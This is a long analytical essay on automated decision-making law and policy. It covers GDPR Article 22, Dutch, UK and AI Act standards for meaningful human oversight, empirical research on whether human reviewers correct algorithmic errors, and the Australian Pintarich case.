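The best argument for a general prohibition is that it makes the organisation act first. The organisation knows what its software does and why it chose that software, and under a prohibition it must find a justification before it refuses anyone. If automated decisions are allowed by default, it can start immediately, and the person affected has to understand the notice, recognise a mistake and ask for help. People who are ill, in debt or unfamiliar with the language are the least likely to do this, and decisions about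 benefits and credit often concern them.

A right to human intervention after the decision can also come too late. Suppose the benefits office wrongly stops a payment of €250 a week and a human corrects the mistake after eight weeks. The claimant eventually receives the €2,000, but she has gone two months without it, and her landlord may already have evicted her for unpaid rent.

Opponents reply that a general prohibition also covers decisions nobody wants to prevent. Article 22 applies to favourable decisions as well as harmful ones, because approving a grant has a legal effect just as refusing one does. In the electricity scheme, the office would need legal authority to pay 9,800 pensioners overnight as well as to refuse the other 2,200 applicants. Legislators have recognised this problem in narrower fields. The EU's data protection directive for police and prosecutors refers to "adverse"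 legal effects, and Germany's data protection statute lets insurers automate decisions that give customers what they asked for.

A second objection is that the exceptions leave the prohibition with little effect. The Austrian regulator accepted an energy company's automated refusal under the contract exception, and banks can make the same argument about loans. If most commercial decisions qualify, customers in the EU and the UK get similar protection, namely a person who reconsiders the decision when the customer complains. The objection is stronger against the Council's version of Article 22 than against the current text, because the Council's version would make the contract exception easier to use. It is weak where no contract exists, because the prohibition still requires a public authority to obtain legislation, and a parliament can then debate the system and set conditions.

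Supporters of permission also argue that a ban encourages concealment, because it gives an organisation a reason to have an employee sign everything and to describe the software as mere support. If the law allowed automation, the organisation could admit to it and offer proper review. But the British safeguards apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so a British company can still avoid the duty to inform people and reconsider decisions by claiming that an employee took part. Canada's Directive deals with this incentive better because it also covers systems that support decisions.

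The choice of default matters most when the harm comes before any review and none of the commercial exceptions applies. This is true of decisions to stop someone's subsistence income, dismiss her from her job or remove her from the country, and prohibiting automation is justified for them even if software makes fewer mistakes on average. An automatic approval does the applicant no such harm, and neither does a refusal that she can reverse the next day by correcting a typing error. Permitting automation in the last two cases, with notice and a quick review, would do people little harm.

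A legislature could write that distinction into Article 22 by limiting the prohibition to adverse decisions that are hard to reverse. It would then have to decide whether a refused loan qualifies, which is hard. A customer who can get the same loan from another bank loses only a little time, but if every bank buys its scores from the same agency, a customer refused by one may be refused by all of them.

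## What makes human involvement meaningful

Article 22 of the GDPR and the British safeguards that replaced it both depend on how much a person must do before a decision counts as human. The British statute calls the standard "meaningful human involvement", but Parliament's only guidance on what this means is that anyone assessing the involvement must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

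Human involvement is meaningful if a person can change the outcome and considers the case closely enough to know whether she should. She needs authority to depart from the software's output, competence to understand it, access to facts beyond it, and time to consider them. She must also use her power in the case at hand. If she lacks any one of these, she may contribute nothing even if she has all the others.

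### The elements of the standard

A person can have formal authority to correct an automated system but be unable to use it in practice. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes a manager who receives an automatic alert about an underperforming employee. He sees at once that the system has linked the alert to the wrong person, but nobody has told him how to correct it.

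Other reviewers know how to override the output but are afraid to. When Polish employment offices introduced a program that profiled jobseekers, the staff handbook warned that the system recorded every change. A trainer told staff in the pilot not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely overrode the program. The Dutch regulator concludes that organisations should not punish reviewers for mistakes, but adds that reviewers may still face consequences for incorrect decisions. It does not explain when mistakes would have consequences, which a cautious officer would want to know.

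To be competent, a reviewer must know the subject and have a general idea of how the software reaches its results, including when it is likely to be wrong. Some models are too complex for this. *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' summary of responses to the draft, reports that some respondents thought nobody can meaningfully review a model whose workings no one can explain. An officer can still do so if she can decide a claim from the file and ignore the model's score, but proper review then takes longer because she has to repeat the whole assessment. The regulator also suggests a "team in the loop", in which people who know the subject work with colleagues who understand the software.

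A reviewer who sees only the data the software used will seldom find a reason to disagree, so access to further facts matters. The Dutch draft mentions a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary payment look like fraud, and an address field that is blank because the person's address is protected. A human may recognise either one quickly, or may need to contact the person. The reviewer needs the power to ask questions but should not have to use it every time, because questions can be intrusive and data protection law limits what an office may collect.

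The way software presents the facts of a case affects what reviewers do with them. A red risk score can make them suspect guilt before they have read anything, and a label such as "potential fraudster" can influence how they read the rest. Some respondents to the consultation thought software should not present reviewers with a finished decision. A benefits tool could instead list the conflicting income figures and leave the officer to work out why they differ.

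The time needed for a meaningful review varies from decision to decision, as the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, accepts. But a daily quota of decisions is a warning sign, because an officer who spends more time on one applicant must then spend less on another.

An officer can exercise her authority over a decision and still agree with the software. If she reads the file and concludes that the software was right, she has exercised as much judgment as an officer who overturns its recommendation, provided she would have changed the result if the file had called for it.

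### What the regulators ask for

The European guidelines on Article 22 set out the basic test. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, the EU's data protection authorities adopted them in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018, and the European Data Protection Board endorsed them that May. The passage on human involvement requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person responsible must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The authorities did not mention time in this passage, but they told organisations to record in their data protection impact assessments the degree of human involvement and at what stage it happens.

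The Dutch regulator turned this test into practical questions for the people who design a review process. It published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, after the consultation. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* describes four parts:

- People: reviewers consider all relevant factors, including those the software leaves out, and know enough about AI.
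- Technology: the interface presents data in context and does not encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.
- Process: the review comes at the right point, the workload is manageable and reviewers have real authority to override.
- Governance: the organisation documents its policy, trains staff and monitors the process, with override rates among its measures.

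*Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (Dutch Digital Government, 2025) adds that human intervention should serve a practical purpose and not be merely symbolic. In the March draft, the regulator stressed that its questions were not a checklist, because not all of them would suit every process.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is stricter about when the review must happen. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of draft guidance from 31 March, the reviewer should:

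- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, limits and risks; and
- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision before it takes effect, and the organisation to keep a record of what they did. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because if an office checks 50 of 1,000 automated refusals, the other 950 have had no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement.

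One of the ICO's examples shows how much its criteria leave open. A clocking-in system reports that an employee has repeatedly been late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before issuing a warning, which the ICO considers meaningful involvement. In a similar case in the Dutch draft, a warehouse worker clocked in late because of a dentist's appointment, and the reviewer notices the reason. A manager who looked only at the clocking-in data might never learn about such an appointment, but would still fit the ICO's example. The Dutch version is more useful to the employee because it covers what else the reviewer could find out.

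The British guidance does not appear to be final. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the consultation closed on 29 May 2026 and that the ICO expected to publish the final text in the summer. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The guidance will inform a statutory code, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Courts will have to take the code into account where it is relevant, which they do not have to do with ordinary guidance. Mondaq does not expect the code to take effect until 2027.

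### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the supplier of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 concerns design. The supplier must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

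- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output; and
- stop the system.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as the benefits office, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Neither article mentions time for review, although an officer with three minutes a file could argue that she lacks the "necessary support".

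The table compares the demands of these texts. The Dutch column follows the March 2025 draft.

| Element | European guidelines | Dutch draft | UK draft | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Yes | Yes, without fear of punishment | Yes | Yes |
| Competence | Yes | Yes, possibly shared in a team | Yes | Yes |
| Facts beyond the output | All relevant data | Yes, including facts the software lacks | The data and factors behind the decision | Not expressly |
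| Time | Not mentioned | Enough for the decision, with no fixed minimum | Not among the criteria | Not mentioned |
| Judgment in each case | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a record | No |

The last row reflects a difference in purpose. The data protection texts focus on whether a human took part in a particular decision, while the AI Act generally focuses on whether humans can control the system.

### A required step and a supervisor

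A person is a required step in a decision if the process cannot finish without her. She supervises the system if she can see how it is behaving and intervene when it goes wrong. A developer can make her a required step simply by making the software wait for her click, but supervision depends on what she knows and has the power to do. An office can therefore have an officer click on every decision without anyone supervising the software.

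In a 2019 study that Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens quotes, Ben Wagner describes poorly paid content moderators at a large social network who judged posts that an algorithm had flagged, typically in a few seconds each. They took part in every decision, but Wagner found it hard to call them "actual decision makers". He suspected that they were there partly to suggest human agency where there was very little.

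A person can also supervise an automated system without being a required step in its decisions. Suppose software decides 1,000 benefit claims a day, and an analyst notices that the refusal rate has jumped from 20% to 35%. She stops the system before it refuses an extra 150 people the next day. She may have prevented more harm than an officer could by reading files one at a time, but every decision was still solely automated because nobody judged any of the claims.

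An office that makes serious decisions has good reason to have officers review individual cases and an analyst look for patterns across them. Suppose the office's software wrongly refuses 20 people with the same rare condition, among 2,000 refusals that ten officers share equally. Each officer will see about two of these people and may not suspect a pattern. The analyst could find it by comparing refusals across conditions, but she would not know about the medical letter that one applicant sent last week.

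### Three minutes a file

Suppose the officer in the benefits office still receives 200 recommended refusals a week, but her other duties leave only ten hours to review them, or three minutes for each file. As before, she overturns two recommendations and confirms the rest, so her override rate is 1%.

A 1% override rate could come from an officer who found the only two errors or from one who missed 18 out of 20. If she never overturns a correct refusal, her override rate equals the software's error rate multiplied by the share of errors she catches. The result is 1% if the software is wrong 10% of the time and she catches 10% of its errors, or if it is wrong 1% of the time and she catches them all. The office knows her override rate, but to tell these cases apart it also needs the software's error rate or the share of errors she catches.

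A high override rate would not prove much either. If 20 of the 200 recommendations were wrong and she overturned 20 at random, on average she would correct two errors and wrongly approve 18 claims. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sensibly treats the override rate only as a starting point for investigation.

The office could go further by having a second officer re-examine a random 50 of the 198 confirmed refusals, spending an hour on each without seeing the score or the first officer's conclusion. If 18 of the 198 were wrong, a reliable second officer would expect to find four or five of them, and the chance that the sample contained none is below 1%. If the first officer had caught every error, the second would find none. The check takes 50 hours, which is too long to do every week, but the office could do it a few times a year.

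The Dutch regulator also suggests introducing misleading data or outputs to see whether reviewers notice. Suppose the office adds 20 test files with wrong recommendations over several months. If the officer catches two, her catch rate is about 10%, so the two real errors she corrects each week are probably out of a total of about 20. If she catches 18, the weekly total is probably just over two. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and it assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. The office must also keep the test files separate from real claims, so that no applicant receives a decision based on false data.

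A log of the time she spends on each file would show whether she divides her time evenly, which the average does not. She could spend one minute on each of 190 files and 41 minutes on each of the other ten, which also adds up to ten hours. Those ten applicants would have had a careful review, but the other 190 would probably have had no meaningful human involvement under the UK draft, because the ICO expects a proper review of every decision.

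Written reasons would help if the officer had to give them for confirmations as well as reversals. If she had to write a justification only when she disagreed, and each took ten minutes, 20 reversals would take 200 minutes and leave her two minutes to read each file. The more errors she found, the less time she would have to look for others, and colleagues who never disagreed would finish early. Requiring a short note on every file, naming the document that decided the matter, would remove this penalty for disagreeing. At 30 seconds each, 200 notes would take 100 minutes, so the office would have to allow for them in her workload.

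If these records show that she misses most errors, the office will probably have to give her more time. If a proper reading takes 12 minutes, 200 files take 40 hours, which is ten hours each for four officers. An office that cannot provide those hours should treat the refusals as automated and look for legislation that permits them.

### Compliance on paper

Critics can fairly object that an office could appear to meet this standard without changing any of its decisions. It can document a reviewer's authority with a line in a job description and their competence with a certificate from a half-day course. It can link the full file to the screen and add a box marked "I have considered all the evidence". This may be enough to persuade a regulator who looks only at documents.

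Respondents to the Dutch consultation raised a more serious problem, which is that an organisation can blame individual reviewers for mistakes that often result from broad choices about the software and the process. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, respondents warned that the reviewers' involvement could make a system seem legitimate while reducing accountability for it. Some also described "policy washing", in which officials build a political decision into technology and nobody later takes responsibility for it. In the benefits office, a manager could set a severe cut-off, give the officer three minutes per file and then blame her for the 18 errors she missed.

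Some evidence suggests that weak human review is common. The ICO examined recruitment at more than 30 employers and found that they often relied on automated tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

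Regulators judge whether human involvement is meaningful by examining what reviewers do. The ICO did this before the current British law existed. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) reports the ICO's warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. Frequent agreement is therefore acceptable if the organisation has evidence to support it. In its November 2026 report on advertising, the ICO repeated that some human involvement does not necessarily take a decision outside the rules, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*. The Amsterdam court that ruled against Uber also looked beyond the formal role of the company's employees.

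This is a good partial answer, because a certificate cannot help an officer catch planted errors. But an office that designs its own test can make it easy by planting obvious errors, such as a claimant born in 1820, and then report that its officers caught nearly all of them. A test using errors from refusals that tribunals have overturned would be much harder to manipulate. However, the Dutch regulator only suggests such tests in its draft, so an office that expects a bad result can decide not to run one.

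Tests can also make officers more cautious. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring may discourage reviewers from openly questioning an algorithm, much as the record of changes did in Poland. An office could reduce this risk by using poor results to correct workloads and software before it considers disciplining anyone.

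## Whether human oversight works: the evidence

Rules that require human oversight rely on people to notice when software is wrong and correct the decision. Researchers have tested whether police officers, civil servants, recruiters, doctors and judges do this. The results are mostly discouraging, but they depend on what these people knew and on whether the researchers compared them with the software alone, with unaided humans or with the better of the two.

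### Green's review of 41 policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents. Most were laws or bills, and the rest were official guidance and papers about controversial American risk tools. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that oversight works. When they mentioned research, they usually did so to warn that people rely too heavily on software.

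Green concludes from studies up to 2021 that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. He also argues that the policies make poor systems look safe and shift the blame to their operators. In Detroit, for example, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

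Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be banned. It would then have to show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm and that the algorithm improves their decisions. Green suggests first testing members of the public in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then testing the officials who would use the system. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted a similar procedure for surveillance technology in 2018. After approval, the agency would keep monitoring how its staff used the algorithm.

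Under this proposal, the benefits office could not justify its scoring model by saying that an officer signs every refusal. If the office had no evidence that her review worked, she would have to decide the claims without the model.

### Deference to software and to stereotypes

Automation bias takes two forms. People may fail to act because the software raised no alarm, or follow its advice even though other evidence contradicts it. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, in which police judged the software's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were.

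Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. The researchers found no evidence that participants deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert. This does not show that participants were good at spotting a bad prediction, because they might have trusted both sources too much.

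The second experiment had 904 participants and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, which the researchers call selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from software or an expert.

In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants showed neither bias. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud and used a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade, and officials in countries without such a scandal may behave more like the participants in the second experiment.

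An office's statistics could easily hide selective adherence. Suppose the benefits model recommends refusing 100 applicants from a minority and 100 from the majority, and ten recommendations in each group are wrong. If the officer corrects eight of the errors affecting the majority and two of those affecting the minority, her override rate is 5%, the same as if she had corrected five in each group.

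### Recruiters and bankers with a biased system

In an experiment published in 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory advice from AI. The 1,400 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an ordinary AI system that discriminated or one designed to be fair.

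The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their decisions showed less gender bias when they used the fair system, although their own prejudices still had some effect. In later interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests before fairness.

The recruiters would have struggled to do much better judging one case at a time. A recruiter who sees the software rank a man with six years' experience above a woman with five has no reason to suspect that women need an extra year of experience to get the same score. An employer that wants to prevent this should test and repair the software before giving it to recruiters.

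### Judges who see a risk score

The best evidence from real decisions comes from American courts, where researchers have randomised whether judges see a risk score. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a defendant's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that he will miss a court date, be arrested again or be arrested for a violent offence. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation, such as releasing him without payment or requiring cash bail, a deposit he must pay the court to be released.

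It is difficult to judge whether the score helps because some mistakes can't be observed. If a judge sets bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody learns whether he would have come to court if released. Randomly choosing the cases in which judges see the score lets researchers estimate the difference it makes to the number of mistakes, though not the total. Suppose judges without the score release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 100 of those released miss court. Judges with the score release 720 of another 1,000, and 105 miss court. Because the groups were chosen at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would come to court if released. Judges with the score released 615 such people instead of 600, so they set needless bail for about 15 fewer. They also released five more people who missed court, so the score prevented about ten mistakes overall.

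*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but the researchers found no significant improvement in accuracy. They presented these interim data to illustrate their method, not as the trial's final result.

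They also estimated that the PSA, deciding alone, would have required bail from more people who would not have offended or missed court if released, especially among non-white defendants. When they looked at new violent crime, the PSA also made significantly more mistakes overall than the judges.

Whether the judges did better still depends on how bad needless bail is compared with a mistaken release. For missed court dates, the data clearly favoured the judges only if needless bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release. For violent crime, the judges did better as long as needless bail was at least 0.35 times as bad. Someone who considers a violent crime ten times worse than needless bail could not conclude from this trial that the judges were better.

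In the Dane County trial, judges did no better with the PSA than without it, which is the comparison a county needs when deciding whether to buy it. A legislator deciding whether to prohibit solely automated decisions needs a different comparison, between judges and the PSA alone, and judges did better on violent crime. This second result does not fit well with Green's claim that officials tend to override algorithms for the worse.

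*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of the PSA, covering 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges there made the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing, and were much harsher than the PSA. Without the score, they set cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases. Seeing the score lowered this to 46.1%. Among only the cases in which the PSA recommended release, the share given cash bail fell from about 80% to 72%.

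The table compares the two trials, using percentages calculated from the researchers' figures.

| | Dane County, score hidden | Dane County, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% | 81.7% | 76.4% |
| PSA recommended against simple release | 36.5% | 35.3% | 34.0% | 35.9% |

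The score raised judges' agreement with its recommendations by about six percentage points in both Dane County and Utah, though judges in both places still sometimes departed from them. In Dane County, judges set bail more often when the score recommended it and less often when it did not, so the overall bail rate barely changed. In Utah, the main effect was more releases.

Other American evidence also suggests small effects. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) studied Travis County, Texas, which introduced risk assessment overnight. Bonds requiring no payment rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither change lasted more than two months. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* attributes the tools' limited impact on bail and detention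 to judges frequently ignoring them. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, concludes that AI aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial decisions and sentencing.

These results may have little bearing on the benefits office. A judge can usually disregard a score without explaining herself to a manager, while an officer with three minutes a file has less time and less independence. A laboratory experiment could isolate the effect of time by giving some officers three minutes and others twelve. The researchers would know the right answers and could plant errors, but the participants would not be worrying about next week's caseload or a claimant's rent. A field study includes those pressures but makes it harder to tell which of them caused the result. Researchers in the field can also follow people long enough to see an effect disappear,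 as in Texas.

### Accuracy, fairness and being heard

A human check can improve one of these and leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

Even accuracy is hard to define. The PSA predicts whether someone will offend if released without bail, and the Dane County analysis counted a decision to impose bail as correct if the person would have offended without it. Imai and colleagues argue that a judge also needs to know whether bail would change what the person does. They distinguish four groups: people who would not offend either way, people who would offend either way, people whom bail would stop from offending, and people whom bail would cause to offend. An ordinary risk score puts the second and third groups together, although bail prevents a crime only in the third.

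This also makes it hard to tell whether the harsh judges in Utah were right. When judges who had not seen the PSA score required bail against its recommendation, 14.0% of the defendants were rearrested within two years, compared with 9.8% when the judge and the score both favored release. The judges may have noticed something in the file that the PSA missed. But bail may also have caused some defendants to lose their jobs and made them more likely to offend, and the raw rates cannot separate these explanations.

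Green cites research showing that American judges often treated Black defendants more severely than white defendants with the same risk score. A score can therefore increase racial disparities even if it is equally accurate for both groups, because judges decide when to follow it. In Dane County, showing judges the PSA had no significant effect on the accuracy of their decisions for white or non-white defendants, or for men or women. But the subgroups were smaller than the full sample, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

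None of these results shows whether defendants felt heard. Defendants in the two trials did not know whether the judge had seen the score, so the trials could not easily have measured whether it affected this. In Utah, a human made every decision, but neither the defendant nor a lawyer could say anything beforehand. Anyone who supports human decisions because such decisions respect the defendant should find that procedure inadequate, whatever its error rate.

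The sense of being heard can also be misleading. In a 1990 experiment, the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some students comment on a task before the goals were set, let others comment only afterwards, and gave a third group no say. Students who commented beforehand considered the procedure the fairest, but those who commented too late to change the goals still considered it fairer than those with no say did. An office could exploit this by offering applicants a sympathetic telephone call after every refusal, which might improve satisfaction survey results without reducing the number of wrong refusals.

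### Advice from language models

The PSA is a simple formula, while a language model can read the whole file and give reasons for its recommendation in fluent prose. In 2024, Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a language model on the Dane County cases and found that replacing the judges with it would have made decisions less accurate. Language models have improved greatly since then.

Much of the evidence on professionals who use language models comes from medicine. Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases using their usual reference sources, either with or without GPT-4. Doctors with the model had a median score of 76%, and the others 74%. Access to the model raised scores very little, even though the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

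Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite danger, that doctors would accept bad advice. In Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for half the doctors. These doctors averaged 73% accuracy, compared with 85% for those who received unaltered advice. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and were free to ignore the recommendations. The trial was small and had no group without AI, but it gives little reason to think that training alone solves the problem.

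Better software does not always lead to better joint decisions, and a review of more than 100 experimental studies by Vaccaro and colleagues helps explain why. As described in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), the review found that humans and AI together generally did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations lost accuracy when the AI was better than the human and gained when it was not. Comparing the pair with its better member is a demanding test. If an officer is right 70% of the time, a model 80%, and the two together 76%, the combination counts as a failure even though it is more accurate than the officer alone.

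The benefits office could have the same problem. Suppose the officer catches half the model's errors but also overturns 2% of its correct recommendations. If 20 of 200 recommendations are wrong, she fixes ten errors and adds about four. If a better model gets only two wrong, she fixes one and still adds about four, so her review makes the results worse even though she is just as careful.

Newer models therefore do not remove the difficulty, and they make it more important that people intervene selectively. The doctors in both experiments used models weaker than today's, so the exact figures may no longer hold. An officer who overrides a 2026 model should at least have a specific reason, such as a document the model did not receive.

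### Whether better design would help

Defenders of oversight can reply that these studies show only that bad oversight fails. Many of the participants had little time, did not know the person being assessed, and had no information beyond what the software used.

Green himself mentions a case that supports this reply. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use a risk score when deciding which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. An evaluation found that they overrode many of the score's errors. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they had a basis for recognising when the score made no sense.

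Training has a more limited effect. According to Green, it can reduce some aspects of automation bias but does not eliminate it, and the bias persists even when people have explicit instructions to verify the software's output. This is partly because the task is hard. An agency usually adopts software because it predicts better than its staff, and then asks them to judge when the software is wrong.

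Explaining a model's predictions has also helped less than hoped. Green cites studies in which explanations did not help people use predictions well and sometimes increased their trust in wrong ones. In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were less able to correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. An explanation may still help an applicant challenge a refusal, since she knows her own income and can see if it is misstated. The same explanation may reassure an officer who knows only what is in the file.

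The most promising change is asking people to reach a preliminary view before they see the software's answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and similar techniques on 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The techniques reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Officers might dislike these designs too, and their managers would have to pay for the extra time. An officer who must form her own view of all 200 files needs the full 40 hours a week, so the software saves her almost no work.

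The office could use those hours better by having the software find claims on which the officer and the model disagree. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that officers get 80 of every 1,000 claims wrong and the model gets 50 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only four claims, and exactly one would be wrong on 122. A second officer could examine those 122 closely. If she decided 90% of them correctly, about 12 errors would remain. With the four that nobody noticed, that makes about 16. The real figure would be higher because some errors would be related. For instance, if a medical letter never reached the file, both the officer and the model would miss it. But even 30 errors would be fewer than either makes alone.

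Green objects to systems that are unjust even when they are accurate, and well-designed oversight would not answer that objection. He thinks effective oversight could make such systems harder to challenge, because an agency could point to its careful reviewers when critics asked whether it should use the system at all. A legislature has to settle that question before anyone studies how well the reviewers perform.

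### The cost of proving that oversight works

The argument about bad design is convincing only if someone can say in advance what good design is. Otherwise, a defender of oversight can dismiss every study in which oversight failed by faulting how the reviewers worked. Green's proposal avoids this by requiring the agency to choose a design and test it.

Testing takes a lot of time and work, however. Suppose the benefits office wants to know whether a new review procedure reduces wrong decisions from 10% to 8%. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 3,200 files under each procedure, or 6,400 altogether. At 200 recommended refusals a week, this would take 32 weeks, and someone would also have to establish the right answer for every file. A national agency could manage this, but a small town probably could not. The town could use results from elsewhere, but they might not apply,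 since Green notes that officials respond differently to algorithms depending on how each institution introduces them.

The Texas results raise another difficulty, because a laboratory test before launch cannot show what officials will do several months later. An agency could introduce the system in a few randomly chosen offices and compare them with the rest for a year. But this would mean using the system on real applicants before proving that it works, which Green's proposal forbids. A limited trial, with prompt correction of any wrong refusals, would be a reasonable exception for decisions that are easy to reverse, but much harder to justify for deportation.

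Green's rule also favours existing practice. If an agency cannot prove that officials work well with software, he would usually have them decide alone, even if nobody has measured how often they are wrong on their own. But if a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, he would leave it mainly to the algorithm. For other decisions, the agency should have to test its unaided officials too. This would add little cost, because a trial of whether software helps officials already needs a group that works without it.

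## Whether a public authority may leave a decision to software

A public authority can comply with data protection law and still lose in court. Suppose legislation lets the benefits office refuse claims by software alone and provides every safeguard the GDPR requires. An applicant could still argue that the body Parliament empowered never decided her claim, or that the office ignored her individual case by applying a fixed rule where the law called for judgment.

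The argument that nobody made the decision draws on the rule against delegation. If a statute gives a power to a particular person or body, nobody else may normally use it. Under the *Carltona* doctrine, from a 1943 case, British officials may decide in a minister's name because no minister could handle thousands of cases personally. In *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, Sales (2024) warns against assuming that this doctrine covers software, or that a power to delegate to a person includes a power to delegate to a program.

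The argument about the individual case draws on the law of discretion. An authority that has a choice may follow a policy, but must be willing to depart from it in an unusual case. English lawyers say an authority that refuses to listen has "fettered" its discretion. People can fetter their discretion, or simply approve what others advise, without any software. Sales mentions a Home Secretary who acted unlawfully as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice.

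### A letter without a decision

In November 2014 an Australian taxpayer named Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, according to HWL Ebsworth's *The ATO and when a Decision is not a Decision* (2018). He asked the tax office to waive the interest. According to Harwood Andrews' *Automated processes*, an officer with the power to waive it entered information into a computer-based template, apparently without checking the finished text. The resulting letter said the tax office would accept about A$839,000, including interest, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich paid. The tax office then demanded more interest and argued that nobody had decided to waive it.

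Two of the three judges in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) agreed with the tax office. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) sets out their test, under which a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of that conclusion. The majority accepted that the letter to Pintarich, on a natural reading, waived the interest. But the officer had not reached a conclusion about waiving it, so there was no decision.

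Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to change with how governments work, since software could now make complex decisions without any human mental process. He also objected to letting an authority disown an apparent decision because of what its officer had or had not been thinking. The High Court refused to hear an appeal. According to Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*, the tax office considers the majority's ruling consistent with earlier authority.

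The majority's test could also count against an authority. If the benefits office's software refused 200 applicants and no officer reached a conclusion about any of them, the applicants could say that the office still had to decide their claims. Under Kerr's approach, the office would have made 200 decisions, and a court could examine each one. I think Kerr's approach protects people better, because someone who has lost her income needs a court to examine the refusal rather than whether it exists. But a programming error that sent 12,000 mistaken approvals would also produce 12,000 decisions, which the office would need a legal power to correct.

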